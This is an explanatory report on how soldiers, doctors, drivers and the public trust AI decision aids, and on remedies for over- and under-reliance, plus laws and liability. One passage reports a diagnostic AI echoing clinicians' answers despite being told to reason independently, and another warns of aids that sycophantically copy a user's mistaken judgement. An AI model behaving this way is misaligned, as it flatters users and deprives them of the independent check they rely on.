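Lushenko thinks senior officers have learned to support technologies they distrust because their superiors describe those technologies as decisive. This is plausible in a hierarchy, but officers could do the same without their superiors' influence if the alternatives seemed worse. An officer who believes that an AI would stop 70 percent of incoming missiles and a human crew 40 percent can sensibly support using the AI because it would stop more missiles, and still distrust it because it would let through three in ten.

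The trust and support ratings are also hard to compare because they have no common unit. Someone who answers 3 for trust and 4 for support may be equally enthusiastic on both. Differences between groups are more informative. If machine oversight lowers trust much more than support, as it may have done for battlefield decisions, people are evidently treating the two questions differently.

The evidence that fear of missing out raises officers' trust in AI is also mixed. Officers who thought other countries' use of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust it more, but telling officers in the conjoint experiment that a rival already had the technology did not raise their trust. Perhaps officers who already like AI are more receptive to arguments about an arms race.

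People's support for a technology can also be weaker than their other attitudes toward it would suggest. Lushenko mentions a survey in which US Army chaplains regarded some uses of drones as legitimate but supported them less strongly.

### What the public accepts from military AI

In *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence*, Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues (2025) noted that there was little research on how the public saw military AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) have since helped to fill that gap with *Beyond Killer Robots*, which reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026.

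Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not directly involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

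In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention, but its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the scale runs from 1 to 7.) The two lethal uses that leave the decision to a person were rated higher than that system in every country, so on average these publics tend to accept targeting aids.

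An average near the middle can hide a deep split. If half a country chose 1 and the other half 7, the average would be 4, the same as if everybody were undecided. The averages also leave out people who said they could not judge a particular use.

General opinions about AI predicted the answers best. Respondents' average rating of the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much they thought AI benefits society. It was 0.17 points higher for each extra point on a scale of support for military force. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to the average rating, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system.

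People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may see AI as powerful and therefore necessary for defence, or may think it is important for both good and ill. A simpler possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This would also help explain why people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had predicted the opposite.

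The survey took place a month before the US campaign against Iran began and American missiles hit the school in Minab. Opinion may have changed since then, and one survey cannot show a trend.

### Willingness to ride in a driverless car

In surveys by the American motoring association AAA, the share of US drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, then fell to 66 percent in 2024 and about 60 percent in early 2025. The share who said they would trust riding in one rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in 2025.

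These answers are now old for such a fast-growing service. About four-fifths of the driverless miles Waymo had covered by June 2026 came after the end of 2024, so few of AAA's respondents can have ridden in a robotaxi before they answered. A robotaxi company can also grow despite low public trust, because 13 percent of American drivers is roughly 30 million people, far more than the present fleets could carry.

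AAA's question is more personal than those about military AI. A driver who says no is thinking about their own safety, while most of Jungherr and colleagues' respondents will neither operate a targeting aid nor live near its targets. Researchers could put a comparable question to soldiers by asking whether they would advance towards a position that an AI had marked as free of enemies.

### The conditions soldiers and civilians set

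Officers and the public both want a human in control when a machine can kill. The American officers objected most to autonomous strikes, and the publics in all nine countries gave the autonomous system their lowest ratings. Driverless cars also remove human control, which may be partly why many people fear them even though they crash less often than human drivers.

Proof that AI performs well also matters to both groups. Lushenko cites work by Kreps and colleagues showing that greater accuracy raises public support for AI. He also cites a separate experiment in which the risk of hitting the wrong target reduced Americans' support for autonomous weapons more than any other factor. The Finnish officers also wanted to understand how a system works, and even an excellent record might not give them that understanding.

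Regulation clearly raised the American officers' trust, but Kreps and colleagues found that it made no difference to public support. One reason for the difference may be that officers have to answer for mistakes. Lushenko suggests that approval from Congress could help protect commanders from blame. Officers who favoured such approval reported more trust, although the evidence for that link is weak.

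The Finnish officers were particularly clear about who should answer for harm, and several gave ethical and criminal-law reasons for leaving a human responsible for any use of lethal force. Sparrow similarly says in the podcast that a computer cannot stand trial for war crimes or explain to a grieving relative why a soldier died. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask the public who should be responsible if an AI system picked the wrong target.

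The surveys also did not include anyone in an active war zone. The philosopher Adam Henschke expects civilians to distrust an invading army that they believe takes its orders from AI, even if the army obeys the laws of war. People living under AI-assisted bombing may set very different conditions for trust than people in Germany or Taiwan do, or may think no condition would be enough.

### Why answers may not match behaviour

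The officers in Lushenko's survey could take an imaginary system's "maximum precision" as given, but an officer using a real targeting aid has to judge its precision from limited tests and incomplete reports. Someone who demands 95 percent accuracy in a questionnaire may not know whether the system they actually use reaches it. As Lushenko acknowledges, the survey also leaves out the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a real crisis.

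Officers may also give the answers their profession expects. They have spent years learning to protect civilians and obey the law, and a war college is a natural place to show it. Their superiors' enthusiasm for AI could have the opposite effect, raising stated support without changing private opinion. The officers answered anonymously, and the conjoint design varied so many features at once that no single one stood out as a test of character. Both reduce the problem, but officers can still tell which answer is respectable when they read about heavy civilian casualties.

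Even sincere answers may predict little about behavior, since the West Point cadets reported about as much trust in AI as the public but followed its wrong advice far less often. To test the officers' stated conditions, researchers could ask each officer how accurate a targeting aid must be before they would rely on it, then have them work with one that is more or less accurate than that. If officers followed the more accurate and less accurate aids equally often, their stated conditions would be a poor guide to how they would use a real one.

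## What has been tried to make people rely on AI when they should

The officers and members of the public in these surveys wanted AI that they could understand and supervise, and that someone would be accountable for. Designers have tried to meet these wishes with explanations, warnings and training, and governments have tried rules. These measures improve decisions only if they help people tell right advice from wrong, but many just make people follow all advice more often or less often.

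Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases and the AI is right in 80 of them. If the person follows the AI in a random 80 percent of cases, they decide 68 correctly. If a warning lowers that share to 60 percent, they follow wrong advice 12 times instead of 16, but decide only 56 cases correctly. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would think the warning had worked.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that second opinions and designs that force people to think made people better at telling when to rely on AI and when not to. Showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference, nor did several common kinds of explanation. They also note that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and that researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance.

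### Explanations and source data

Explanations are supposed to let people check the machine's reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined a photograph of the car with its specifications. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but did not help them override wrong advice.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts from the photograph and the specifications. They followed the AI more often when the two verdicts agreed, but behaved no differently when they conflicted. The researchers had set the AI to be right 75 percent of the time in both situations, so neither agreement nor conflict indicated whether it was right. In most real systems a conflict between sources would be a warning, so it is worrying that people ignored it. Agreement can also mislead if both verdicts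 come from the same outdated database.

Sources may help more than explanations because people can check them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers, while people relied less on the wrong ones when it gave citations. Reading the sources takes time, however. Source data also narrowed the gap between AI and human intelligence in the Israeli experiments, but it is unclear whether the data helped officers spot mistakes.

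Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as happened in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Before seeing explanations, participants scored 49.8 percent, even though they had seen the answers of an AI that was right about 76 percent of the time. They needed to follow the AI more, and those most confident at the start were the least likely to do so.

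### Displayed confidence

Confidence scores are meant to help people decide which advice to doubt. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people in an earlier experiment followed confident advice more readily, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If, for example, both are right 60 percent of the time on difficult cases, accuracy will be about the same whoever decides. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept less advice but did not make them more accurate.

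An AI's confidence scores are often wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one whose confidence was highest when it was least accurate. But they had repeated trials in which they could find out whether the AI had been right, and officers using a targeting aid seldom get that feedback.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a trial with 72 doctors. The doctors assessed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had planted serious errors in its advice on three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, this half saw a numerical rating and a traffic light, both calculated from the verdicts of three other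 language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

The traffic light relies on other models to check ChatGPT's answer, so it works only if they do not share ChatGPT's mistakes. They are likely to detect an error that a researcher has inserted into the answer, but similar models may also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then turn green. The trial also tested the average accuracy and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

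General warnings have done less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports an experiment in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied its answer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but mostly did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

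People who reach their own answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this approach and two others: making people wait 30 seconds for the advice, and making them click to see it. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. The AI gave the right answer for 75 percent of the pictures.

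The three designs worked about equally well. Taken together, they reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64 to 48 percent and raised the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong from 8 to 27 percent. This undid only part of the harm, since people with no AI got 49 percent of the same meals right.

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57 percent with the forcing designs and 56 percent without. People did better when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent on meals where it was right. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the systems they liked and trusted most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) similarly warns that too much friction adds mental load and can harm performance.

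Asking the person first does not guarantee an independent second opinion, because the AI may copy the person's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with a language model that gave its answer either before or after theirs and then summarized where the two differed. They report accuracy of 85 percent when the AI answered first and 82 percent when it answered second, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using ordinary reference material.

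The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. This happened even though the AI was instructed to reason independently. The simplest solution is to hide the clinician's answer from the AI until it has produced its own.

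### Prompting a second look

Another approach is to alert people only when they miss something the machine rates as suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, in Germany's breast-screening programme. If a radiologist judged a scan harmless but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

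Among 260,739 women screened with the software, radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 cases and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts shown. Radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on a scan with an alert and 30 seconds on one the software had not classified. If the alert accounts for all of the difference, it added about 43 hours of reading in total, or 13 minutes for each cancer diagnosed.

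Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so although the study adjusted for differences in the scans and the readers, a randomized trial would be stronger evidence. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software. The number of cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts is unknown.

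This prompt corrects a person who has missed something, but not one who has accepted wrong advice. In that case, someone else has to take the second look. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second radiologists had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a colleague. But this AI was less accurate than the human first readers, and the final decisions were less accurate when the AI gave the first opinion.

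### Training that includes failures

General education about AI does not seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose version had none. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

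Teaching people about particular failures is more promising, but it can mislead them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people the kinds of question on which a language model tends to fail. They became better at predicting its mistakes in 10 subjects and worse in 4. People may learn more from experiencing failures than from having them described. The simulator drivers, for example, reacted faster after their car had reached its limits several times.

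Trainers have to show failures more often than they happen in service, because a system that is 99% accurate makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 cases. But trainees who see it fail half the time may stop using it, as the Australian officers did with their labels. One solution is to teach people to recognize failures in one set of exercises and let them experience the real error rate in another. The exercises would need updating whenever the software or the enemy's methods changed.

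### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring addresses inattention, such as looking at a phone, which none of the remedies for AI advice can correct. If warnings from an eye-tracking camera have no effect, the car may slow down or turn off its driving assistance. Since July 2026 the European Union has required a distraction warning in all newly registered cars.

The camera has to allow some glances away, or it would annoy drivers who are checking a mirror. Nkusi and colleagues' system allowed 5 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 139 metres. Drivers also adapt, like the Tesla owners who took their hands off the wheel sooner after each reminder.

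Even perfect monitoring would not catch the drivers on Volvo's test track who watched the obstacle and hit it anyway. An armed force could use software to check whether an officer had opened the images before approving a target. That would catch officers who approved without looking, but not those who looked and assumed the machine was right.

### Getting people to accept good advice

Most of these remedies slow people down or make them doubt the AI, so they are wrong for people who already reject too much of its advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining images of the esophagus disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16 percent of cases. Experienced doctors were particularly reluctant to trust it. The paper suggests explanations and confidence scores but does not test them.

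One remedy with experimental support is to give people some control over the algorithm's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in later experiments that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and that they forecast better as a result. The adjustments need a limit because unlimited changes could undo the algorithm's advantage. This remedy would be hard to apply to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fire a weapon.

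An organization therefore has to find out whether its staff rely on AI too much or too little before choosing a remedy. It could measure how often they follow the AI's advice when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong. The same staff may need opposite remedies for different tasks.

### Aids that decide as their users would

Another way to raise trust is to build an AI that makes the same choices as its user. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called In the Moment that investigates whether this makes people more willing to delegate decisions where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. Its main example is triage, deciding which casualties to treat first.

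*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the University of Massachusetts Lowell and the company SoarTech. 263 civilians with no medical training made triage decisions, then rated their trust in an artificial decision-maker that had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when it had made the same choice. But in the larger of the two samples, whether the choices matched accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in trust ratings (a correlation of 0.15).

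Smith and colleagues' figures do not support their further conclusion that explanations had most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. The differences were far from statistically significant, and they were larger among people who disagreed. Having no explanation, rather than one available at the click of a button, lowered the odds of higher trust by 36 percent among people who disagreed with the AI and by about 10 percent among those who agreed.

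The pilot measured trust, and nobody delegated a decision, so it cannot show whether matching leads to better decisions. Matching could lead to worse decisions if the AI copies its user's judgement of how badly someone is bleeding, including any mistakes, as a sycophantic chatbot would. Agreement is also persuasive when it is wrong. In the quiz experiments reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team missed correct advice 64.5 percent of the time.

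Designers could avoid much of this by matching the aid's priorities to the user's without changing its factual estimates. A medic and an aid would then agree on how much risk to accept for a small chance of saving a life, but would still disagree about who is bleeding most. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios built around such priorities, including risk aversion. The developers of the scenarios identified these priorities partly by interviewing triage experts.

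An AI aid should not match some of its user's priorities. *ALIGN* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether to treat a thief or a less badly injured person who tried to stop the theft. The unmodified AI treats the thief first, but when set to value "moral desert" it treats the other person first. A medic who thinks this way might leave wounded enemies until last. The First Geneva Convention forbids that, because it allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An aid matched to this medic would encourage the violation, while one that disagreed might prevent it.

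People do not always want an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40 percent of choices, appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. This preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks. The share who refused all three rose from 12 percent when the AI would be consulted to 38 percent when it would act for them, so matching people's values was not always enough to make them willing to delegate.

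### When a fixed rule should settle the dispute

After the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says otherwise. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the danger is over. A few warnings still take priority over TCAS, including those for a stall or terrain ahead.

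The rule suits this problem partly because the crew has seconds to act, and the two aircraft's systems can coordinate their instructions faster than a controller with a slower radar picture. Engineers can also test the system against huge numbers of simulated encounters, because aircraft obey known physics and neither crew is trying to deceive the other. A needless climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm, so following TCAS makes sense even if many of its instructions are unnecessary.

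*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a military example. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle of climb and the pilot keeps their hands off the stick, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. This is also a fast, repeatable physics problem.

Identifying a target resembles these cases only in that it sometimes has to be done quickly. An enemy can imitate whatever the software looks for, and a missile fired at an airliner does far more harm than an unnecessary climb. A rule could still work for a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming shells over an empty sea. For most targets, it is safer to let either the person or the machine stop an attack but require both to agree before starting one, although more real threats then get through.

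### What the laws require

Most laws and policies on AI don't specify whether the person or the machine should prevail when they disagree. They are meant to ensure that a person can overrule the machine, or that someone is accountable for the result.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status | Does it cover targeting aids? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Directive 3000.09** | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Pentagon policy, revised in January 2023 | Not when they only advise |
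| **Political Declaration on military AI** | States should train users to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias | Launched in 2023; not legally binding | Yes |
| **UN talks on autonomous weapons** | None yet | Drafting agreed in November 2026 | The talks are about weapons |
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand, disregard and stop it | Passed in 2024; starting dates vary | No; military uses are exempt |
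| **UK Automated Vehicles Act** | The company behind an authorized self-driving car answers for how it drives | Passed in 2024; full operation planned for late 2027 | No |

The American directive does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a defence system that then fires by itself. Kahn thinks the directive is flexible on purpose, because the right amount of human control depends on the system.

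The UN talks may produce something stricter. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. But Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the focus on autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from software that selects and nominates targets. They argue that this software can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement, although a person formally makes the decision.

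Article 14 comes closest to the subject of the experiments, because under it overseers should be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. That is a modest goal, since general warnings have achieved little. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

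The EU AI Act's obligations for most high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both. Under either timetable, the makers of most diagnostic aids do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

Driving law is clearer about responsibility. Drivers who use driver assistance are usually responsible for what the car does. Under the British act, a person in an authorized self-driving car is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but must take over when the car gives proper notice. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to a driverless car's manufacturer when the car breaks a traffic law.

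Courts can still divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash and the driver two-thirds. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone.

### How liability affects disagreement

A professional who wrongly contradicts an AI leaves a record of having ignored a correct warning. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the American public to act as jurors in a case about a missed brain bleed. About 73 percent sided against the radiologist when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50 percent when the AI had missed it too.

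Agreeing with an AI also gives doctors some protection in treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that mock jurors judged doctors more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors got no similar benefit from rejecting its advice to give unusual care.

These experiments measured jurors' opinions, so they show that doctors have a reason to defer, but not that they do. Higher stakes can also make people defer less. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who saw wrong AI advice admitted they didn't know the answer only 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people without advice. When those who saw it could earn money for accuracy, the figure rose to 7 percent, and they became more likely to override the advice.

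The difference may be that rewarding people for accuracy gives them a reason to check the machine, while penalising them mainly for mistaken overrides gives them a reason to agree with it. A hospital or an army could reduce the pressure to agree by protecting staff who record a sensible reason for disagreeing, whatever the outcome. It would also have to treat accepting a wrong recommendation without question as seriously as rejecting a right one.

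### Does required human approval protect people?

Kahn argues that a "human in the loop" can create a false sense of security, because adding a person does not by itself make a machine safer and may add to the burden on someone already under stress. Kahn puts more faith in testing, doctrine and training, over which armed forces have unusual control.

The person may also be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Before Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, the operator had failed to watch the road, but Uber had designed a job that few people can do well for long. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

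An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target is in a similar position. Requiring the officer's signature shows who approved a mistaken strike but does little to prevent one. It may even make mistakes more likely if analysts check less carefully because they expect the officer to catch their errors.

The case for human approval is that people catch some of the machine's mistakes. In the German screening programme, the software marked 154,891 scans as normal, but radiologists still read them and found 20 cancers. They also called back 1,905 women from this group, nearly all of whom did not have cancer. At the average of 39 seconds per scan, reading them all would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

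Those radiologists had the original images, training in reading them and the authority to disagree. A human check on a strike can also be worth the time if the reviewer has the same advantages. Giving each of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign another 30 minutes of independent checking would take 6,500 hours. If that prevented mistaken strikes on 1 percent of the targets, it would take 50 hours of checking to prevent each mistaken strike. A reviewer who saw only the finished recommendation could spend the same 30 minutes on each target and prevent almost no mistaken strikes.
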